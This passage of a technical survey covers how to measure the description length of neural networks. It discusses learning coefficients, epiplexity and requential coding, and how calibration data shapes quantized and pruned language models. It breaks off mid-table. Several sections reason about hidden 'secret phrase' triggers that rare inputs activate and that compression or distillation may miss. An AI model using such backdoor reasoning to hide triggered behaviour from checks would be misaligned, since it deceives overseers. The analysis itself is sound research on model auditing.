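No program can do this with far fewer bits. Here, a program "flags" a 64-bit opening if it answers "yes" to most inputs that begin with that opening. Any program that meets the 0.001 tolerance must flag s, because otherwise it would be wrong on at least half of the inputs that begin with s, an error of at least 0.005. Every other flagged opening adds at least half of its own probability to the error, so the program can flag at most about 0.2% of all openings, or roughly 2^55. Anyone who has the program can list the flagged openings and identify s by its position in the list, which takes 55 bits. Since s has no description much shorter than 64 bits, the program must supply the other nine. At a tolerance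 of 10^-6, the same argument gives 19 bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi study the general case, in which a set represents one of its members and the member's index in the set recovers it.

All of these counts hold only up to additive constants, which depend on the programming language and could easily exceed ten bits, so the figure of ten bits means little by itself. But if the trigger is a million random bits long instead of 64, describing the function exactly takes a million extra bits, while describing it to within a tolerance of 0.001 still takes only about ten. No reasonable constant can account for a difference that large.

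The description length also depends on whether the receiver already has D. In the definition above, D only determines whether a program is accurate enough, and the program can't consult it. A receiver who has D, perhaps as a large sample of inputs, can find s by looking for the one 64-bit opening that 1% of them share. The instruction "answer yes to the opening that is far too common" then describes f exactly in a constant number of bits. The 64 bits are now part of the description of D, which is about 64 bits longer than that of a uniform distribution. A quoted description length should therefore be accompanied by a statement of what the receiver already has. Blier and Ollivier's code, for example, assumes that the receiver has all the training images.

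### Counting nearby weight settings

Nobody can search through all programs to find the shortest one for a real network, so researchers instead estimate how precisely the weights must be specified. If many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well as the trained one, the description can omit most of the weights' digits and so be shorter.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, averaged over the data distribution, and a ball of settings around it. Let V(e) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than e. Specifying this region within the ball takes

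−log₂(V(e) / volume of the ball) bits.

A region that fills a quarter of the ball takes two bits to specify. The number of bits is the average-loss counterpart of the constant C in Bushnaq's error bound.

Two of their examples show how much the shape of the loss matters. Both have two weights between −1 and 1, so the weights range over a square, used here instead of a ball. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below a tolerance of 0.0001 form a small disk that covers 0.008% of the square and takes 13.6 bits to specify. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the settings within the same tolerance form a cross along the two axes that covers 19% of the square and takes 2.4 bits to specify. Tightening the tolerance to 10^-8 raises the two figures to 26.9 and 5.7 bits.

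For small e, the volume is roughly proportional to e^λ, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how fast this volume shrinks as the allowed loss increase shrinks. Lau and colleagues describe it informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. It is 1 for the disk and ¼ for the cross. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, it is d/2 whatever the data. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and Lau and colleagues note that it then "depends on the underlying data distribution".

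A network with two weights illustrates this dependence. Each input has exactly one of two features, the network outputs the weight for that feature, and the correct output is always zero. If the second feature never occurs, the average squared error is w₁². The second weight can then take any value without changing the error, and λ is ½. If the second feature occurs in one input in a million, the average error is almost exactly w₁² + 0.000001w₂². The error now increases as either weight moves away from zero, though very slowly for w₂, so λ is 1, as it would be if both features were common.

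The coefficient describes the limit in which the tolerance shrinks to zero, where a one-in-a-million feature counts as much as any other. At practical tolerances, such a feature hardly counts. As long as e is above about a millionth, w₂ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and halving the tolerance adds half a bit. It adds a full bit only when e is well below a millionth. In this example, λ depends only on which features ever occur, while the number of bits at a given tolerance also depends on how often they occur.

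### What the estimates leave out

To estimate λ for a large network, Lau and colleagues take the weights on a random walk around w*, using noisy training steps and a constant pull back toward w*. They multiply the average rise in loss by nβ, which sets how strongly the walk favors low loss. For a loss of w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½, the correct value of λ.

The estimate can miss rare features. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 in their work on language models. In the two-feature network, if the random walk keeps both weights between −1 and 1, this setting gives an estimate of about 0.50001, while the true coefficient is 1. The estimate misses almost all of the second weight's contribution because changing that weight affects only one input in a million.

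Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, study the same effect in language models. They split the distribution of text into patterns that they call modes, each with a strength. One strong mode in a large collection of English text links phrases such as "in response" and "in order" to the next word, "to". If a sequence always has the same continuation, and that continuation never occurs elsewhere, the strength of the mode linking them is the square root of the sequence's probability. A secret phrase with a unique fixed reply would form such a mode, which would be very weak if the phrase were rare.

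Chen and Murfet prove that removing all modes below some threshold from the data barely changes practical estimates of λ. The estimates therefore describe a simplified "effective" distribution. Raising nβ makes weaker modes affect the estimates. The proof assumes that the model's predictions and gradients are insensitive to the weak modes. They give plausible reasons for this assumption but don't establish it for a trained language model.

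Parameter settings with the same average loss can compute different functions, a weakness we also saw with DeMoss and colleagues' compressed networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid this by comparing outputs directly. They estimate the volume of settings whose outputs have a KL divergence from the trained network's outputs, averaged over a dataset of inputs, below a tolerance. This is closer to the description length of a fixed function, and it doesn't require correct answers for the inputs.

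The description length still depends on which inputs are in the dataset. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, several pixels were not used in any image. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the measured outputs, so the volume of weight settings that met the tolerance was infinite. Each setting was therefore weighted by its probability under the random distribution from which training starts, which keeps the total finite.

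For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from this starting distribution would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) That corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights. The original weights take at most 32 bits each, so this figure can't be close to the length of the shortest description. One reason it is too high is that the method tends to underestimate the volume, often by a huge factor, and so overestimates the bits. The method may be more useful for comparing networks. Scherlis and Belrose find that networks that memorize their training data and generalize badly occupy smaller volumes than networks that generalize well.

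### Compressing the Pythia models

If λ measures how precisely one must specify the weights, networks with a larger λ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this prediction and test it on language models.

In their theory, sender and receiver agree on a finite list of reference functions, close enough together that every function the network can compute is within a small tolerance of one on the list. Each reference function gets a codeword whose length is −log₂ of its share of the weight space, so functions that occupy more volume have shorter codewords. With n training examples, a tolerance much finer than 1/n isn't useful, because the data can't distinguish functions that are closer than this. At that tolerance, sending the function takes about λ log₂ n bits, so doubling the amount of data adds about λ bits. The proof assumes that some setting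 of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

For ordinary rounding, their argument is looser. Suppose there are d weights and the grid has spacing h. A rounding cell, the set of all weight settings that round to the same stored weights, then has a volume of about h^d. If that volume may not exceed V(e), the number of bits needed is roughly

bits per weight = (λ/d) log₂(1/e).

However, a cell can have less volume than the acceptable region and still stick out of it. Suppose the loss is w₁² and w₂ can take any value. The formula gives ¼ log₂(1/e) bits per weight, but a grid with the same spacing for both weights needs about twice that. Only a code that uses no bits for w₂ could match the formula.

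Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They estimated λ for each checkpoint on the Pile, the text collection used to train these models. They then rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. This number rose with the estimated λ, and the relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98). They excluded checkpoints outside this range from the fits.

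The fits are good evidence that the two quantities are correlated, but weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the fits use the number of values itself. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/e) is 1. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, while even a grid with only two values takes one bit, so terms missing from the formula must account for much of the result. Both quantities also grow during training, and plots against the training step look similar to plots against λ, so a relation between λ and compressibility across models at the same stage of training would be more convincing.

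Other compression methods gave less clear results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a larger λ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. The pruning results were too irregular to compare with λ.

The tolerance of 0.5 is also very large. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.5 typically lowers the probability given to the correct next token by about 39%, which is enough to change much of a model's behavior. Other tolerances reportedly gave similar curves, so the choice of 0.5 probably doesn't explain the correlation.

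Urdshals and colleagues accept that the result depends on the inputs, because the choice of loss function and dataset determines which of the model's abilities the compression will preserve. They suggest that limits calculated from general training text may be too pessimistic for a single ability, because large models use much of their capacity to memorize text that the ability may not need. This could matter for security, since copying one dangerous capability may take far fewer bits than copying the whole model.

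### The same attention head on different data

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) compare the same network weights on different data. To compute their refined coefficient, they vary only the weights of a chosen component and measure the loss on a chosen distribution, which need not be the training distribution. The coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to halve a small error on that distribution when only that component can change.

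The paper studies transformers with two layers of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". Other heads, which the paper calls multigram heads, mostly store common combinations of tokens.

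One of their models had two induction heads in its second layer. On the training data, a broad mixture of text, the two heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training. On code from GitHub, one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other. The multigram heads in that layer had much lower coefficients on code than the induction heads. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because code repeats names and syntax often but contains few of the word combinations that multigram heads store.

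The researchers checked the difference between the two induction heads by switching off each in turn and finding the tokens where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tokens tended to occur in patterns with punctuation and special characters, so the coefficient probably reflected a real specialization. Both measurements used the same network, so a head's complexity had no single value until the researchers chose the data.

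Wang and colleagues have more confidence in the order of the estimates than in their exact values. The estimator assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, and they say there is no clear way to confirm this. A network trained on mixed text is even less likely to be at a minimum for code alone.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure the structure that a learner with limited computing time can find in data. For a random dataset X and a time limit T, consider every program that can assign probabilities to datasets within the limit. Choose the one that minimizes

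program length + expected number of bits needed to encode X using the program's probabilities.

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of X. The expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to such a learner. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability predicts it as well as any program can.

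Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata show that entropy and epiplexity can vary separately. A cellular automaton is a row of on-off cells that all update at each step by a fixed rule. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from its random starting state. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and both quantities were low. Under rule 30, they learned nothing, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short, and a learner with unlimited time could predict the row by running them.

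Epiplexity needs no separate tolerance, because the size of the dataset takes its place. A longer program is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds. In the 64-bit trigger example, suppose X is a list of inputs and we count only the bits needed to encode f's answers. Under uniform inputs, storing s saves more bits than it adds only with roughly 2^64 examples. If 1% of inputs begin with s, a thousand examples are enough. Encoding the answers for those thousand examples takes about 81 bits if the program stores none of s, and about five if it stores the first ten bits.

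But epiplexity is a property of the data and the time limit, not of any particular network. The definition uses the best program for the data, while a given network may have learned less than that program contains, or something else entirely. Editing a trained network to respond to a secret phrase doesn't change the epiplexity of its training data. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any specific new task.

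One could apply epiplexity more directly to a fixed network f by sampling inputs from D, recording f's outputs, and measuring the epiplexity of the outputs given the inputs. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version that would allow this. The result would be similar to K(f; D, e), but with a time limit added and the number of examples in place of e. It would still depend on D.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks and calculating how many bits it takes to describe the training process. Their simpler method uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss. A network that improves a lot over a long time has a large area and has presumably absorbed a lot of information. The area equals the length of a code like Blier and Ollivier's, which sends the data without sending any weights, minus the length of the data when coded with the final network. Finzi and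 colleagues call the method heuristic because both lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest ones, so their difference may be too small.

Yang and colleagues have since proved that the expected area is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Image classifiers often fit their labels this closely, but language models usually don't, because the next word is rarely certain. The proof therefore doesn't cover most language models, which are the models people most want an estimate for.

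The more rigorous method encodes an actual network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, train a "student" network on text it generates, with a "teacher" network choosing the samples. At each step, the student proposes many batches of text, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The teacher accepts one using a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the accepted batch's index, which takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. If their distributions already match, the step takes almost no bits. The receiver repeats the student's training and gets the same student without having the teacher.

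For large language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the code takes about one bit per weight, far below the 11 bits per weight of bit-exact file compression. If the receiver's computer does the same arithmetic, the message describes the student exactly on every possible input, so a network's exact description can be much shorter than its compressed weights. Sending a model this way could be extremely slow because the number of proposals can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the message's length without constructing it.

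The same message is only a lossy description of the teacher, and the input distribution is the text that the teacher tends to produce. Suppose the teacher has a special response to a secret phrase that almost never appears in that text. The accepted batches would almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the student would have no examples of the response to learn from. The student could still match the teacher closely on ordinary text, and the message would be practically the same length with or without the special response in the teacher.

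## How do compression methods build in a choice of inputs?

Engineers who compress a language model rarely state an input distribution or a tolerance, but they need some version of both to choose a number of bits. Helcig and colleagues make the tolerance explicit by searching for the smallest file that meets a chosen standard of fidelity. They apply two standards to the same models.

The stricter standard compares the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to the next token. Suppose that at some point in a text the original gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, while the compressed model gives them 60% and 40%. Taking the smaller probability for each token and adding them up gives an overlap of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If both models draw their next token at random, and we link the two draws so that they match as often as possible, they match 90% of the time. The expected acceptance rate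 is the average of this overlap over many positions in a text:

expected acceptance rate = average over positions of Σₖ min(p(k), q(k)).

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the sum runs over the ten tokens that the original considers most likely.

Under the looser standard, Helcig and colleagues accept a compressed model if it keeps at least 99% of the original's average score on benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Most released models generate text partly at random, so even an uncompressed model's scores vary by about 1% from run to run.

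| Model | Bits per weight for the next-token standard | Bits per weight for the benchmark standard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.70 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.98 | 3.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.19 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.55 | 3.59 |

The next-token standard was an expected acceptance rate of at least 98.5% or 99%, depending on the model. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B cover only some of its layers. The others stay at 16 bits per weight, so the whole file averages more than 3.3 bits per weight. For Llama-3.3-70B, the sizes needed to meet the two standards differ by about 3 bits per weight, or 26 gigabytes. Bit-exact compression, which needs neither a tolerance nor an input distribution, takes about 11 bits per weight.

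The same file can meet one standard and miss the other. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B made with QTIP, a more elaborate quantizer, kept 99.9% of the original's average benchmark score, but its expected acceptance rate was only 95.4%. The 4.72-bit version of Qwen3-8B matched the original on the benchmarks but wrote 2.2% more reasoning text before answering grade-school math problems. The 5.70-bit version wrote no more than the original.

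Helcig and colleagues average the acceptance rate over positions in 512 calibration samples, and do not appear to name the text collection the samples come from. The choice of text matters because the rate is an average. A rate of 99% could mean a shift of one percentage point at every position, or a completely different prediction at one position in 100. If a type of request accounts for one position in 1,000, the compressed model's answers to it can change completely while the rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

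Agreement varies with the subject. In a small test, Helcig and colleagues had the original Qwen3-8B answer 15 prompts, then checked at each token whether the 5.70-bit version would have made the same first choice. The two versions agreed on 98.1% of the 6,531 tokens overall, with 99.6% agreement for a cookie recipe and 96.1% for an explanation of mRNA vaccines. The researchers describe all the differences as minor changes of style.

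The benchmark standard adds a second set of inputs, the benchmark questions. To avoid testing every possible file, Helcig and colleagues run the benchmarks on the original and on one compressed version, usually at about 4 bits. They assume the loss in score is proportional to the KL divergence on the calibration samples, and calculate how much divergence they can allow. The final number of bits therefore depends on both the calibration text and the benchmarks.

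### The price of a weight error

The calibration samples also affect the value each weight is rounded to. Helcig and colleagues quantize each layer with GPTQ, which rounds the weights to keep the layer's output on the calibration data close to the original. SparseGPT, a pruning method, has the same objective. Neither method needs correct answers for the calibration text, because the target is the original layer's output.

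Consider one output of a layer, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the numbers arriving from the previous layer. If compression changes each weight wⱼ by δⱼ, the output changes by δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …. Squaring this change and averaging it over the calibration tokens gives

average squared change = Σⱼ Σₖ δⱼ δₖ Mⱼₖ,

where Mⱼₖ is the average of xⱼxₖ over those tokens. Apart from a constant factor, the table of these averages is the matrix XᵀX that Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, give in their account of SparseGPT. It contains everything that the objective takes from the calibration data.

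The entry Mⱼⱼ is the mean square of input j, and it determines how much an error in weight j alone changes the output. Gao and colleagues' linear model with uncorrelated inputs weights errors in the same way. In a real network, many inputs are correlated, and the entries for pairs of different inputs determine how far an error in one weight can cancel an error in another.

GPTQ and SparseGPT both use this cancellation. Suppose two inputs each have a mean square of 1, the average of their product is 0.9, and the first input's weight is 0.5. Setting that weight to zero gives the output a mean squared error of 0.25. If the method also raises the other weight by 0.45, the error falls to 0.0475, because the second input is usually close to the first. But when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, the output is too high by 0.45, whereas deleting the weight without compensation would have caused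 no error. The correction works only if the two inputs are correlated as they were in the calibration data.

Helcig and colleagues use the calibration samples again to divide the bits among the layers. They start with every group of layers at 8 bits, switch the groups to a lower precision one at a time in random order, and record how much each switch lowers the acceptance rate. They average the drop for each switch over many random orders, and an optimization program then finds the division of bits with the smallest total drop. In Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive parts of the attention layers received 8 bits per weight, and most of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, received 4 or 5. A different set of samples could lead to a different division.

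A small error in each layer's output doesn't guarantee a small error in the network's final output, because later layers can enlarge it. The expected acceptance rate is a useful check because it measures the final output. But when engineers compute the layer errors and the acceptance rate on the same samples, neither measures how the network behaves on other inputs.

### A weight that one input in a thousand uses

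An example with two weights shows how this objective treats a rare feature. The common weight is 1.0 and multiplies a feature that is always 1. The rare weight is 0.4 and multiplies a feature that is 1 for one input in 1,000 and 0 for the rest. Rounding the rare weight to 0 changes the output by 0.4 whenever the rare feature occurs, a squared error of 0.16. Averaged over all inputs, the squared error is only 0.00016.

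Erasing the rare weight increases the average error about as much as changing the common weight from 1.0 to 0.987. A method that minimizes the average error would therefore erase the rare weight rather than introduce a 2% error in the common one. This is sensible if only the average matters, but anyone who relies on the rare feature loses the weight's entire contribution.

The calculation uses the feature's true frequency, but in practice the method has only a sample of inputs. In pruning experiments, the sample is often 128 sequences of text. If one sequence in 1,000 contains the feature, the probability that none of the 128 contains it is 0.999^128, or about 88%. In that case, the mean square of the rare input is zero in the sample, so the objective assigns no penalty to changing its weight. If one of the 128 sequences does contain the feature, its frequency in the sample is about eight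 times its true frequency, and the estimated penalty is much too high.

With 512 sequences, the chance of missing the feature is still 60%. It takes about 3,000 sequences to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the feature occurs in only one sequence in a million, the chance of missing it with 3,000 sequences is 99.7%.

In real networks, unlike in this example, a weight usually contributes to many features, so preserving its effect on common inputs often preserves its effect on rare ones too. Quantizing to 4 bits also tends to keep each weight fairly close to its original value, while pruning can remove a large weight entirely. The choice of calibration data should therefore matter most when compression is aggressive.

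Repeating a search with new samples from the same source doesn't reveal the problem. Helcig and colleagues found that the acceptance rate changed by no more than 0.0005 when they repeated their search with different random seeds. In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers by importance, using activations on calibration text. The median correlation between rankings was 0.98 when they drew a new sample from the same collection, but 0.62 when they switched between Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, another standard text collection. Some neurons kept almost the same rank, while others moved a long way.

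### Compression without calibration data

Plain rounding uses no calibration data. It changes each weight by at most half a grid step, however often the network uses that weight. On a grid with a step of 0.5, the weights 1.0 and 0.4 become 1.0 and 0.5. The error on the rare input is then 0.1, compared with 0.4 when the weight is erased.

Deciding whether the rounded model is good enough requires choosing inputs to test it on. An engineer might measure the loss on a collection of text, accept the 4-bit version and reject the 3-bit one. The text then doesn't affect how any weight is rounded, but it determines how many bits the weights get. With different text or a stricter tolerance, the engineer might have needed 5 bits.

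Some savings do not depend on the inputs. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2. A grid centered on zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2, and a sixth of it lies where there are no weights. With the same number of bits, its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid that covers only the actual range, so the variance of its rounding errors is 1.44 times as large. Under Helcig and colleagues' assumptions about rounding errors, the average squared error in the layer's output grows by the same factor whatever the inputs are, because the layer receives the same inputs with either grid. On Llama-3.1-8B, they reached an acceptance rate of 99% with 5.5 bits per weight when the grids did not have to be centered on zero, and needed 7.0 bits when they did.

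The data-free way to prune a network is to remove the weights closest to zero. Xu and colleagues did this to Qwen2.5-7B, removing 60% of the weights in the pruned layers. The model kept 2% of its original score on general language tests, 1% on math and nothing on code. When they used SparseGPT with ordinary web text at the same sparsity, the model kept 76%, 26% and 6%. In this test, pruning without data failed to protect the less common abilities and also removed nearly all of the common ones.

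### Same sparsity, different abilities

Xu and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. They used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B without further training. Each run used 128 calibration sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, and they averaged the results over eight random seeds. They varied only the source of the calibration text, testing 15 single sources and several mixtures, including one with equal parts general text, commonsense problems, code and math.

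They tested each pruned model on nine benchmarks in four groups. The benchmarks in the general group test how well a model predicts the last word of a passage and answers trivia questions. The table gives each pruned model's scores as percentages of the original model's.

| Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, a collection of web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
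| MetaMath, a set of math problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture weighted toward code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

C4 is a common default for calibration, but a model pruned with it could hardly write a working program. The balanced mixture preserved more than half of the coding score, with general ability only one percentage point lower. MetaMath preserved much more math ability than the balanced mixture did, and the code-heavy mixture preserved more coding ability.

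All four files have the same weight code length if we simply store which weights survived pruning and their values. Recording whether each weight in the pruned layers survived takes about 0.97 bits on average when 40% survive. The surviving weights take 16 bits each, or 6.4 bits averaged over all the weights in those layers. The total is about 7.4 bits per weight for every choice of calibration data, so we can't tell from the file size alone whether a model can still program.

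The usual tests of pruned models would have missed most of this. Across four choices of calibration data, average accuracy on the two commonsense benchmarks, PIQA and ARC-Easy, differed by only 2.85 percentage points. Both are multiple-choice tests, so random guessing alone gives nearly half of the original model's score. The Qwen model that lost almost all of its other abilities after data-free pruning still kept 55% of its commonsense score.

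Coding tests have the opposite bias. A program with one wrong symbol usually fails, so small changes in the probabilities of many tokens can bring the score close to zero. The model may therefore have kept some of its knowledge of code after SparseGPT, despite scoring 0.4%. Still, the choice of inputs determined whether the model could write working code, even though it barely affected the commonsense tests.

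The balanced mixture drew on the training sections of two of the benchmarks, GSM8K for math and MBPP for code, though never on the test questions. It might therefore have done well because it resembled the tests. To check this, Xu and colleagues tried other benchmarks, on which the model pruned with C4 kept 44% of the original score overall and the one pruned with the balanced mixture kept 64%. For code, the figures were 7% and 57%. However, the new coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which were in the original set, so they are not a very independent check.

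The result holds for more than one model. On Qwen2.5-7B, switching the calibration data from C4 to the balanced mixture raised the retained coding score from 6% to 63%. On LLaMA-3.1-70B, it rose from 30% to 69%. The larger model lost less when calibrated on C4, perhaps because more of its weights were redundant.

### Where the choice matters less

The effect is much smaller when compression is mild. At 30% sparsity, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 93.3% of its overall score with C4 and 97.9% with the balanced mixture, a difference of 4.6 points. The difference grew to 9.6 points at 40% sparsity, 17.2 at 50% and 18.8 at 60%. Presumably, a method that removes only a few weights can mostly choose ones that matter little for any kind of text. At higher sparsity, it has to remove weights that matter for some inputs, and the calibration data determine which inputs those are.

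The effect of the calibration data also depends on the pruning method. Wanda, a simpler alternative to SparseGPT, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of its input on the calibration data, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. By the formula above, the square of this score is the error caused by deleting that weight alone. Wanda ignores correlations between inputs and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity, switching from C4 to the balanced mixture raised the overall score by 18.8 points with SparseGPT but only 3.8 with Wanda.

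Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT is more sensitive because it also uses the calibration data to adjust the weights it keeps. The earlier example with two correlated inputs shows how this adjustment can create errors on unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues note that the difference in scores doesn't prove this explanation, and that a proper test would have to vary the two uses of the data separately.

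The smaller effect with Wanda also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same switch raised the overall score by 13.9 points and the retained coding score from 9% to 46%. Even on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the overall score understates the effect. With Wanda, four sources used individually gave overall scores within one point of each other, but the general, coding and math scores varied by 6 to 7 points. These differences nearly canceled out in the overall score because one source preserved more general ability and another more math or code.

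At lower sparsity, adding code to the calibration data doesn't always help preserve coding ability. At 40% sparsity with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 76.8% of its coding score when calibrated on C4 and 74.6% when calibrated on the balanced mixture, which includes code. The difference is small, but it suggests that calibrating on a subject doesn't necessarily protect performance on that subject.

Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) also found a small effect in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*. They removed a quarter of the layers from Vicuna-7B and used calibration data to fit a simple correction for each missing layer. Switching the calibration data between web pages, Wikipedia articles and chatbot instructions changed average accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. But they measured this on seven question-answering and commonsense benchmarks, none of which tested code or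 math. Xu and colleagues' commonsense tests alone would also have shown only a small effect.

### Do quantizers react to the calibration data?

The choice of calibration text can have more than a slight effect on quantization, even though quantization changes every weight only a little, while pruning removes some weights completely. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, applied two quantizers and two pruning methods to the same models with different calibration sets. The table compares coding scores after calibration on Wikipedia articles and on CodeQA, a set of questions and answers about computer code. Both quantizers used 4 bits per weight, and both pruning methods removed half of the weights.

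| Method | LLaMA3-8B, Wikipedia | LLaMA3-8B, CodeQA | Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-7B, CodeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 34.8% | 39.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| AWQ | 38.7% | 44.6% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| SparseGPT | 15.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Wanda | 14.7% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

The quantized models gained 4 to 9 percentage points in coding from CodeQA, compared with 4 for the pruned models. Relative to their scores, the quantized models improved by 11 to 26% and the pruned ones by 26 to 30%. Quantizers may therefore be less sensitive in relative terms, but the choice of inputs clearly affects them. CodeQA also lowered LLaMA3-8B's other scores with GPTQ, from 65.2% to 62.8% in commonsense and from 31.2% to 29.8% in math.

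The language of the calibration text also seems to matter. When He and colleagues quantized LLaMA3-8B with GPTQ, the model scored 31.2% on math after calibration on English text and 16.7% after calibration on Japanese. Qwen2.5-7B was less sensitive to the language. The large gap for LLaMA3-8B suggests that a 4-bit quantizer needs more than a rough sample of any ordinary text.

However, some of these results are erratic. When He and colleagues increased the number of calibration samples for GPTQ from 16 to 128, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 57.7% to 34.0%. That drop is larger than any difference between Wikipedia and CodeQA in the table, and more data of the same kind should not normally lower a score so much. The results are good evidence that calibration data can affect quantized models, but the size of the effect for any one method is uncertain.

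Some quantizers may well be less sensitive than others to the choice of calibration data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* that AWQ is less sensitive than GPTQ in models trained to reason at length. AWQ uses the data to rescale groups of weights before rounding. Unlike GPTQ, it doesn't adjust the remaining weights after each rounding step. He and colleagues' coding scores fit that finding for Qwen2.5-7B, where GPTQ gained more from CodeQA than AWQ did, but not for LLaMA3-8B, where AWQ gained slightly more.

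### Attempts to make the choice less arbitrary

Liu, Saxena and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on one calibration set by measuring each neuron's importance on two. Their method, GPrune-LLM, groups neurons whose importance rankings change by similar amounts between the two sets, then learns how many neurons to remove from each group. When they removed half of LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on seven commonsense benchmarks was 4.9 points higher with GPrune-LLM than with FLAP, the pruning method it builds on.

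GPrune-LLM achieved this partly by removing more of the neurons whose importance depended on the text. In the 20% of groups with the least stable rankings, it kept 35% of the neurons, while FLAP kept 44%. This may be worthwhile for average performance across common tasks. But a neuron that matters only for one kind of text would also have an unstable ranking, so pruning more of these neurons could remove a specialized ability more quickly.

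The model can also generate its own calibration text, so that nobody has to choose a collection. Xu and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, Self-Cal, on LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT at 60% sparsity. The pruned model kept 26% of its coding score, much more than with C4 but only half as much as with the balanced mixture.

They then asked the model for four kinds of text, using prompts such as "Write a Python function that...", and selected varied samples whose predictability was typical of each kind. The retained coding score rose to 47%. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method beat the balanced mixture of real text overall, 75.8% to 74.0%. The researchers still chose the inputs, even though the model wrote every calibration sequence, because they decided which four kinds of text to request. None of the four covers safety-related behavior, which Xu and colleagues leave for future work.

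## Which behaviors change first when typical behavior is preserved?

Compression changes some of a network's behavior even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Engineers usually accept a smaller model if its average accuracy or loss has barely changed, but the average doesn't show which individual answers are different. Some of the early evidence about these differences comes from image classifiers.

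### Images that pruned classifiers label differently

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each of four levels of pruning. For every test image, they found the label that each group of 30 predicted most often. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar if a pruned group's most common label differed from the unpruned group's. This definition doesn't use the correct label, so it measures disagreement between networks rather than error.

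The table gives their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 test images. The last column shows the number of classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Version | Accuracy | Images with a new most common label | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
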